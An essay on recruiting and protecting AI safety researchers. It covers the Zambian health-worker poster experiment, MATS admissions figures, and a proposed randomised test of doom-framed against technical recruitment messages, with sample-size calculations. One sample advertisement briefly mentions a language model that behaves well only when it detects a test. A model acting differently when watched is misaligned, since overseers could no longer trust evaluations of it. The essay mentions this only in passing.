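Red-teamers need more specific protection because they try to make AI models produce harmful material and may spend their days reading about violence or abuse. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) looks at how actors, conflict photographers, content moderators and mental health professionals protect themselves, and suggests how employers could adapt those methods. These proposals address distress caused by the material, which a researcher who studies a model's internal calculations may never see.

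A nonprofit that runs free peer-support groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy reports that earlier participants may have gained four to eight productive hours a week. Those participants were mostly effective altruists in general, and the figure comes from the nonprofit itself. If more staff wanted to join than there were places, an employer could check the figure cheaply by drawing lots and comparing the stress, hours and finished work of staff who got places with those of staff who didn't. The comparison would also help show whether people work less when they become less afraid.

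## Testing a recruitment message and the admissions filter behind it

Nobody seems to have tested whether doom-framed and technical messages bring different people into AI safety work. Economists have run a similar test in recruiting health workers in rural Zambia, and followed the recruits long enough to see whether their patients were healthier.

### Two posters in Zambia

In 2010 Zambia's government created a civil service job called community health assistant and set out to hire two for each of 167 rural communities. The assistants would spend most of their time visiting households. Volunteers and charity workers had done much of this work before. Officials hoped a government career would attract skilled people, but worried it would attract fewer people who wanted to help their neighbours.

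Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) wrote two recruitment posters for *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*. One used the phrase "boost your career" and listed better jobs that recruits might reach later, such as nurse. The other used the line "Want to serve your community?" and promised skills for keeping family and neighbours healthy. Both had the same layout and entry requirements. Of the 48 districts, 24 chosen at random got the career poster and the rest got the service poster.

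The researchers measured the talent of the 1,585 applicants who came to an interview mainly by their final school exam results. They measured prosociality, the wish to help others, by asking applicants whether they expected to stay in the community and by having them choose among pictures of two circles, labelled "self" and "community", that overlapped to different degrees.

Panels of health officials and local residents then chose two people for each post. The table shows the average scores before and after the panels chose.

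| | Career poster | Service poster |
|---|---|---|
| Exam score, all interviewed applicants | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Exam score, people chosen | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Prosociality, all interviewed applicants | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Prosociality, people chosen | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The career poster attracted applicants who had done better at school but seemed less prosocial, as the officials had feared. Among the people chosen, those it had attracted still had higher exam scores but were no less prosocial than the others.

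On arrival at training, each recruit divided 50 beans among cards that named benefits of the job. Those who had seen the career poster put 38% more beans on career opportunities. All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned the same facts about their career prospects, after which the two groups divided their beans in much the same way. Later differences in their work were therefore probably due to who had taken the job, not to what the posters had promised.

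Over the next 18 months, recruits from the career-poster districts each made about 94 more household visits than the other recruits' average of 319. The two groups worked similar hours, but the career-poster recruits held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, 30% more women gave birth at a health centre, and the share of children under five who were underweight was 25% lower. Recruits reported their own visits by text message, so they could have exaggerated, but the figures on children's weight came from a separate survey of households.

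### Why the difference disappeared

Ashraf and colleagues attribute the result to what applicants give up. Able people usually have better alternatives, so they need a stronger reason to take a modestly paid job.

Suppose the job's career benefits are worth 4 points, and helping people is worth up to 5 more, depending on how much the person cares about it. A very able person with an alternative worth 8 will apply only if helping is worth more than 4 to them. A less able person with an alternative worth 3 will apply even if they don't care about helping.

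The service poster did not mention the career benefits, so readers might have guessed they were worth only 2 points. The very able person would then stay away however much they cared, because 2 + 5 is less than 8. The less able person would apply only if helping was worth more than 1 point to them. In this example, the career poster adds some able people who care a lot and some less able people who do not care. A panel that picks the most able applicants keeps the able, caring people and rejects the others.

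The panels favoured ability. An applicant with no particular strengths had a 9% chance of being chosen. Having one of the three best exam scores at a post added 15 to 19 percentage points, and being among the three most prosocial applicants added 3 to 7. For comparison, the researchers also drew two applicants at random from each post, 1,000 times. The applicants in a typical draw had lower exam scores than those the panels chose, and with the career poster they were also less prosocial.

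However, there may have been little trade-off for the panels to remove. In the random draws, which count every post equally, the typical prosociality score was 2.46 for the career poster and 2.54 for the service poster, a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation. Even the larger gap among all interviewed applicants could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.24). The evidence that the career poster led to better work is considerably stronger than the evidence that the panels prevented a loss of prosociality.

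### What does not carry over to AI safety

The Zambian argument gives little reason to expect demanding admissions to stop an alarming message from bringing more anxious people into a fellowship. A strong engineer who turns down an AI company's salary needs a reason to prefer safety work, such as wanting to help, finding the problems fascinating, or being so frightened that only working on the danger brings relief. Picking the most able applicants would keep frightened engineers along with the rest.

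The jobs are also very different. Over half of the Zambians who qualified had done no paid work in the previous year, while a good machine-learning graduate may have several job offers. The panels included local residents and could see national exam results. A health assistant's visits are easy to count, but it can take years to tell whether a piece of alignment research was any good. Both posters offered readers something pleasant, and neither began with a threat.

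Related experiments give conflicting evidence on the trade-off. Ashraf and colleagues cite one by Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, in which higher salaries for civil service jobs attracted better-qualified candidates who were just as prosocial. But they also cite a 2019 experiment by Deserranno on recruitment for a nonprofit job that combined selling products with promoting health. There, expecting higher earnings made prosocial people less likely to apply, and recruits who earned less than they had expected were 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years.

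If a doom-framed message put off curious programmers in the same way, better interviews would not bring them back.

### What MATS selects for

In 2023, MATS replied to critics who feared that fast-growing programmes were filling the field with naive people who deferred too much. It said it advertised mainly by word of mouth, on LessWrong and through AI safety job boards and chat groups, to reach people motivated by catastrophic risk. It paid less than an industry internship, and its application asked difficult questions about AI safety. A month into the programme, fellows had to explain in writing which danger their project addressed and how it would help. MATS also told them to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentors saw the problem without simply adopting their conclusions.

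These are sensible precautions, but MATS gave no evidence that they worked. Advertising mostly to people who already share the field's concerns could even make deference worse.

MATS has become much harder to enter since then. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS puts the admission rate at 33% for summer 2022 and 4.3% for summer 2025. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers, an offer rate of 5.7%. A language model removed about a tenth of the applicants. Language-model scoring then helped narrow the pool to 804, and mentors interviewed or tested 519 of those. For experimental research, the most popular track, research skills made up half the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%.

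Employers look for some qualities that are harder to score. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, spoke to more than ten hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. They wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. The hiring managers MATS interviewed in late 2025 also valued research taste (the ability to pick promising questions). They trusted a recommendation from a colleague they knew more than credentials or publications.

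Some of the shortages have nothing to do with research talent. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) lists the people employers found hardest to hire: chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. An advertisement aimed at machine-learning students would attract few of them, whatever its tone.

People disagree about whether a fellowship should select for concern about extinction. One critic in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* claimed that half the fellows at the end of a recent MATS programme could not really explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd thought the claim was wrong. A MATS mentor was less interested in whether fellows cared about extinction than in whether they wanted a deep understanding of how intelligence works.

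A former fellow suggested that MATS's website might say "AI could kill literally everyone, let's try to do something!" This message would act as a filter before anyone applies. It might put off some people who mainly want MATS on their CV, but it would probably also put off some capable sceptics.

### Whether a filter can detect anxiety, curiosity or independent judgement

None of the MATS stages described above measures anxiety. An interviewer may notice that someone is nervous, but people can be nervous in interviews and calm at work, or the reverse.

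Curiosity is easier to see, at least when an application includes real research. *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* asks applicants to choose a question about what goes on inside a model, gather evidence for and against an answer, and write it up. Nanda looks for scepticism and good taste in problems, and says the ideal application teaches him something new. Some unsuccessful applicants told him they enjoyed the task so much that they decided to pursue research.

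Independent judgement is harder to test. In summer 2026, MATS asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and scored how closely each answer matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors shortlisted 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth by score and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. This does not prove that mentors reward agreement, because people who have read a lot about AI safety may be stronger applicants in other ways. But the analysis recommends keeping the question as a low-effort screen, which would penalise someone who disagreed for good reasons.

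The same question could also favour applicants who saw one message over those who saw another. If the reference ranking puts extinction near the top, a doom-framed advertisement hints at the expected answer. The filter would then treat the two applicant pools differently, whereas the invented example of applicants and entrants assumed it treated them alike.

Applications also predict later work only weakly. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three groups of fellows. Reviewers' scores for research independence seemed to help predict the ratings in two of the groups, but each group had fewer than 70 fellows.

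A coding test did worse. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compared test scores with admissions decisions and with mentors' later ratings. Admitted applicants outscored rejected ones in 70% to 78% of comparisons, but among fellows the scores had almost no relationship with the ratings (correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02). The analysis presents this as strong evidence against using the test. That may be too harsh. Fellows who got in with poor scores probably had some other strength, so the test can look useless among fellows even if it is useful for choosing among all applicants.

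Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect standard. Mentors rate fellows on skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but MATS (2026) found that the four ratings mostly rise and fall together. A mentor who likes a fellow may give higher ratings on all four.

People who hire researchers mostly judge them by observing them over time. In interviews that yams, Jones and colleagues conducted in 2024, the most widely accepted way to identify original thinkers was for several experts to talk with a candidate at length, usually over weeks. Some organisations told MATS that even a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

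A fellowship could test whether its admissions filter favours calm people without changing its advertisements. Outside researchers would give every applicant a confidential neuroticism questionnaire, then compare those admitted with random draws from the same applicant pool, as in Zambia. With 126 people admitted out of 2,203, the comparison would reliably detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. It would not show whether the recruitment message attracts anxious people.

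### Writing and assigning the advertisements

Advertisements used to test the message should be as alike as possible in every other way. Each opening below is about 30 words long. The probabilities are invented, and a real fellowship would have to use its own mentors' estimates.

| Message | Opening |
|---|---|
| Doom-framed | Our mentors put the chance that AI will kill everyone at between 2% and 33%. Some think we have less than ten years to prevent it. Very few people are trying. |
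| Technical | A language model can learn to behave well only when it detects a test. Nobody has a reliable way to catch this. The best clues may be inside the model itself. |
| Mixed | Our mentors put the chance that AI will kill everyone at between 2% and 33%. One reason is that a model may behave well only when it detects a test. |

Everything after the opening should be identical, including the pay, dates, research topics and deadline. All three advertisements should also include the same short exercise. If only the technical one gave readers something to try, the test would not separate the effect of alarm from the effect of having nothing to do about it. Writing two or three versions of each opening would be wise, since one badly worded message can skew the result, as it did in the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues.

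The next step is to assign the messages at random, most simply person by person. Krenk (2023), in *Attracting Talented and Prosocial Applicants*, registered a trial of this kind with a Ghanaian nonprofit that places graduates as teachers. The plan was to send reminder emails to about 2,500 people who had signed up on the nonprofit's website but had not yet applied. Some emails would stress the good that teachers do for children, and others the teachers' own careers. The registration contains no results.

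A fellowship could do the same with its mailing list, but people on the list already know about the fellowship and have probably formed an opinion of the field. To reach newcomers, it would have to advertise in public, where friends show each other posters and forward links. It is then safer to give everyone at a university, or in one advertising region, the same message. The researchers should first group universities in threes, matched on size, the strength of their computer science department and whether they have an AI safety group. They can then randomly assign one message to each university in a group.

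### Measuring people and their work

Ideally, a sample of students at every university would fill in a general personality questionnaire several weeks before the advertisements appear, and researchers could later check which of them applied. If that costs too much, applicants can fill it in when they apply, before they hear whether they got in. Researchers could estimate how much the doom-framed advertisement itself raises applicants' anxiety scores by showing the advertisements to a separate group of students and measuring their anxiety afterwards.

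The questionnaire should measure neuroticism, interest in technical problems for their own sake, commitment to the mission, and expected AI timelines. Asking applicants to assess an ambiguous record of a model's behaviour would be a reasonable way to test whether they weigh evidence even-handedly.

All applicants, or a random sample of them, should also complete the same research task. If only admitted applicants do it, nobody can tell how well the rejected ones would have done. The assessors should not know which advertisement an applicant saw, and should not read the applicant's statement of motives, which might reveal it. MATS already does something similar for current fellows. It says it decides extensions partly by double-blind review, in which the reviewer and the fellow do not know each other's identity (MATS, 2026).

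Everyone who enters the fellowship should hear the same things about the danger, the research and their job prospects, as the Zambian recruits did. Otherwise the researchers could not separate a selection effect from the effect of still believing the advertisement. The study should also count anyone who leaves on hearing the mentors' views on extinction.

The researchers would then follow entrants for two years, including those who leave. They would record burnout, whether entrants still do research, how blinded assessors rate that research, and whether entrants would choose the field again. They should also record moves into work that makes AI more capable. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* helped recruit people at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The clearest change the commenter could point to was a participant who became interested in AI safety, then left a job outside machine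 learning to help make OpenAI's models more capable.

In Zambia, the differences the researchers measured explained only 44% of the gap in household visits, so the career-poster recruits were better partly because of something the researchers hadn't measured. A study that compared only personality scores would miss such a difference.

### How many people the test needs

Researchers usually plan a study to have 80% power at a 5% threshold. In other words, if the messages differ by the stated amount, the study will detect it four times out of five, and if they do not differ at all, it will raise a false alarm one time in twenty. For a difference of *d* standard deviations between two averages, the number of people needed for each message is

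*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The study needs about 390 applicants per message to detect a difference in neuroticism of 0.2 standard deviations, but only about 63 per message to detect a difference of 0.5.

For percentages, the formula is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

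In Greenberg's survey, 59% of respondents had experienced burnout. Detecting a difference between burnout rates of 59% under one message and 49% under the other would take about 390 people per message who enter the field, and far fewer people enter than apply.

A programme the size of MATS could probably run the comparison of applicants. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports between 878 and 2,210 completed applications in each of five rounds. Comparing three messages would require 1,170 applicants, or about 1,570 with a stricter threshold to account for making three comparisons instead of one. But the advertisements would have to bring in most of these applicants, and many applicants hear about MATS in other ways.

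Comparing entrants is far harder. A test of two messages would need 780 entrants, more than six rounds of 126 offers each. At an admission rate of 5.7%, it would need nearly 14,000 applicants. If a fifth of the entrants stopped answering surveys, the study would have to start with about 980 entrants. Several fellowships would have to run the test together, since 780 is about a third of the research places that programmes expected to offer in 2026.

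Splitting one round of 126 people between two messages gives 63 per message, just enough to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, which is large. A fellowship that finds no difference in a single round therefore can't conclude that its message doesn't matter.

Measuring how many people a message drives away requires the largest samples, because so few readers apply. Suppose 1% of readers apply after a technical advertisement and 0.75% after a doom-framed one. Detecting that loss of a quarter of the applicants would take about 22,000 readers for each message.

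All these figures assume that the researchers randomise individuals. Students at the same university tend to resemble one another, so 20 applicants from one university are less informative than 20 from different ones. The required number rises by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of applicants from each university and *ρ* is the share of the variation in a trait that lies between universities. The table shows what this does to the 390 applicants per message. The values of *ρ* are assumptions.

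| Applicants per university | *ρ* | Applicants needed per message | Universities needed per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 470 | 94 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 540 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 760 | 38 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 1,350 | 27 |

When messages are assigned by university, adding universities usually increases statistical power more than getting more applicants from each one. The Zambian experiment shows how much power can be lost by randomising groups instead of individuals. Its two groups of applicants differed in prosociality by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the 1,585 applicants had been randomised individually, a gap that large would have been very unlikely to arise by chance. But the experiment randomised only 48 districts, so the researchers could not rule chance out.

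### Ways the test could go wrong

Some people will see both messages. A student might see the technical advertisement at university and get the doom-framed one from a friend elsewhere. If 10% of the people in each group respond to the other group's message, a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations shrinks to 0.16, and the study needs about 610 applicants per message instead of 390. Researchers should ask applicants which messages they saw, but still analyse them by the message their university received. Dropping everyone who saw both would undo the randomisation, because people who follow AI news closely are more likely to have seen both.

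The test can show what a fellowship gains or loses by repeating a warning of extinction, but not how warnings already in the news have affected the field.

Clicks and applications also don't measure quality. A frightening headline may attract many readers who never finish the form. In Zambia, the career poster drew slightly fewer applicants per post than the service poster (8.7 against 10.0, a difference that could be chance), but its recruits did much more work. A fellowship that counted only applications might have chosen the worse poster. The researchers should publish in advance which outcomes they will compare, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one later.

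The mentors might learn which message each applicant saw and treat the applicants differently. Someone outside the programme should therefore keep the list of assignments until the assessors have finished.

The worst misuse of the test would be to screen applicants on their mental health. Suppose 59% of anxious recruits burned out, compared with 49% of calm ones. A programme that rejected 100 anxious applicants would turn away 41 who would not have burned out. It could expect 49 of the other 59 to have burned out even if they had been calm. Applicants would also learn to lie on the questionnaire, so the honest ones would lose their places.

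To prevent this, the outside researchers should hold the personality answers and give the fellowship only group averages. Applicants should know before they begin that the questionnaire is voluntary and that nobody who chooses fellows will see their answers. If someone's later answers suggest serious distress, the researchers should offer them help without telling their mentor.
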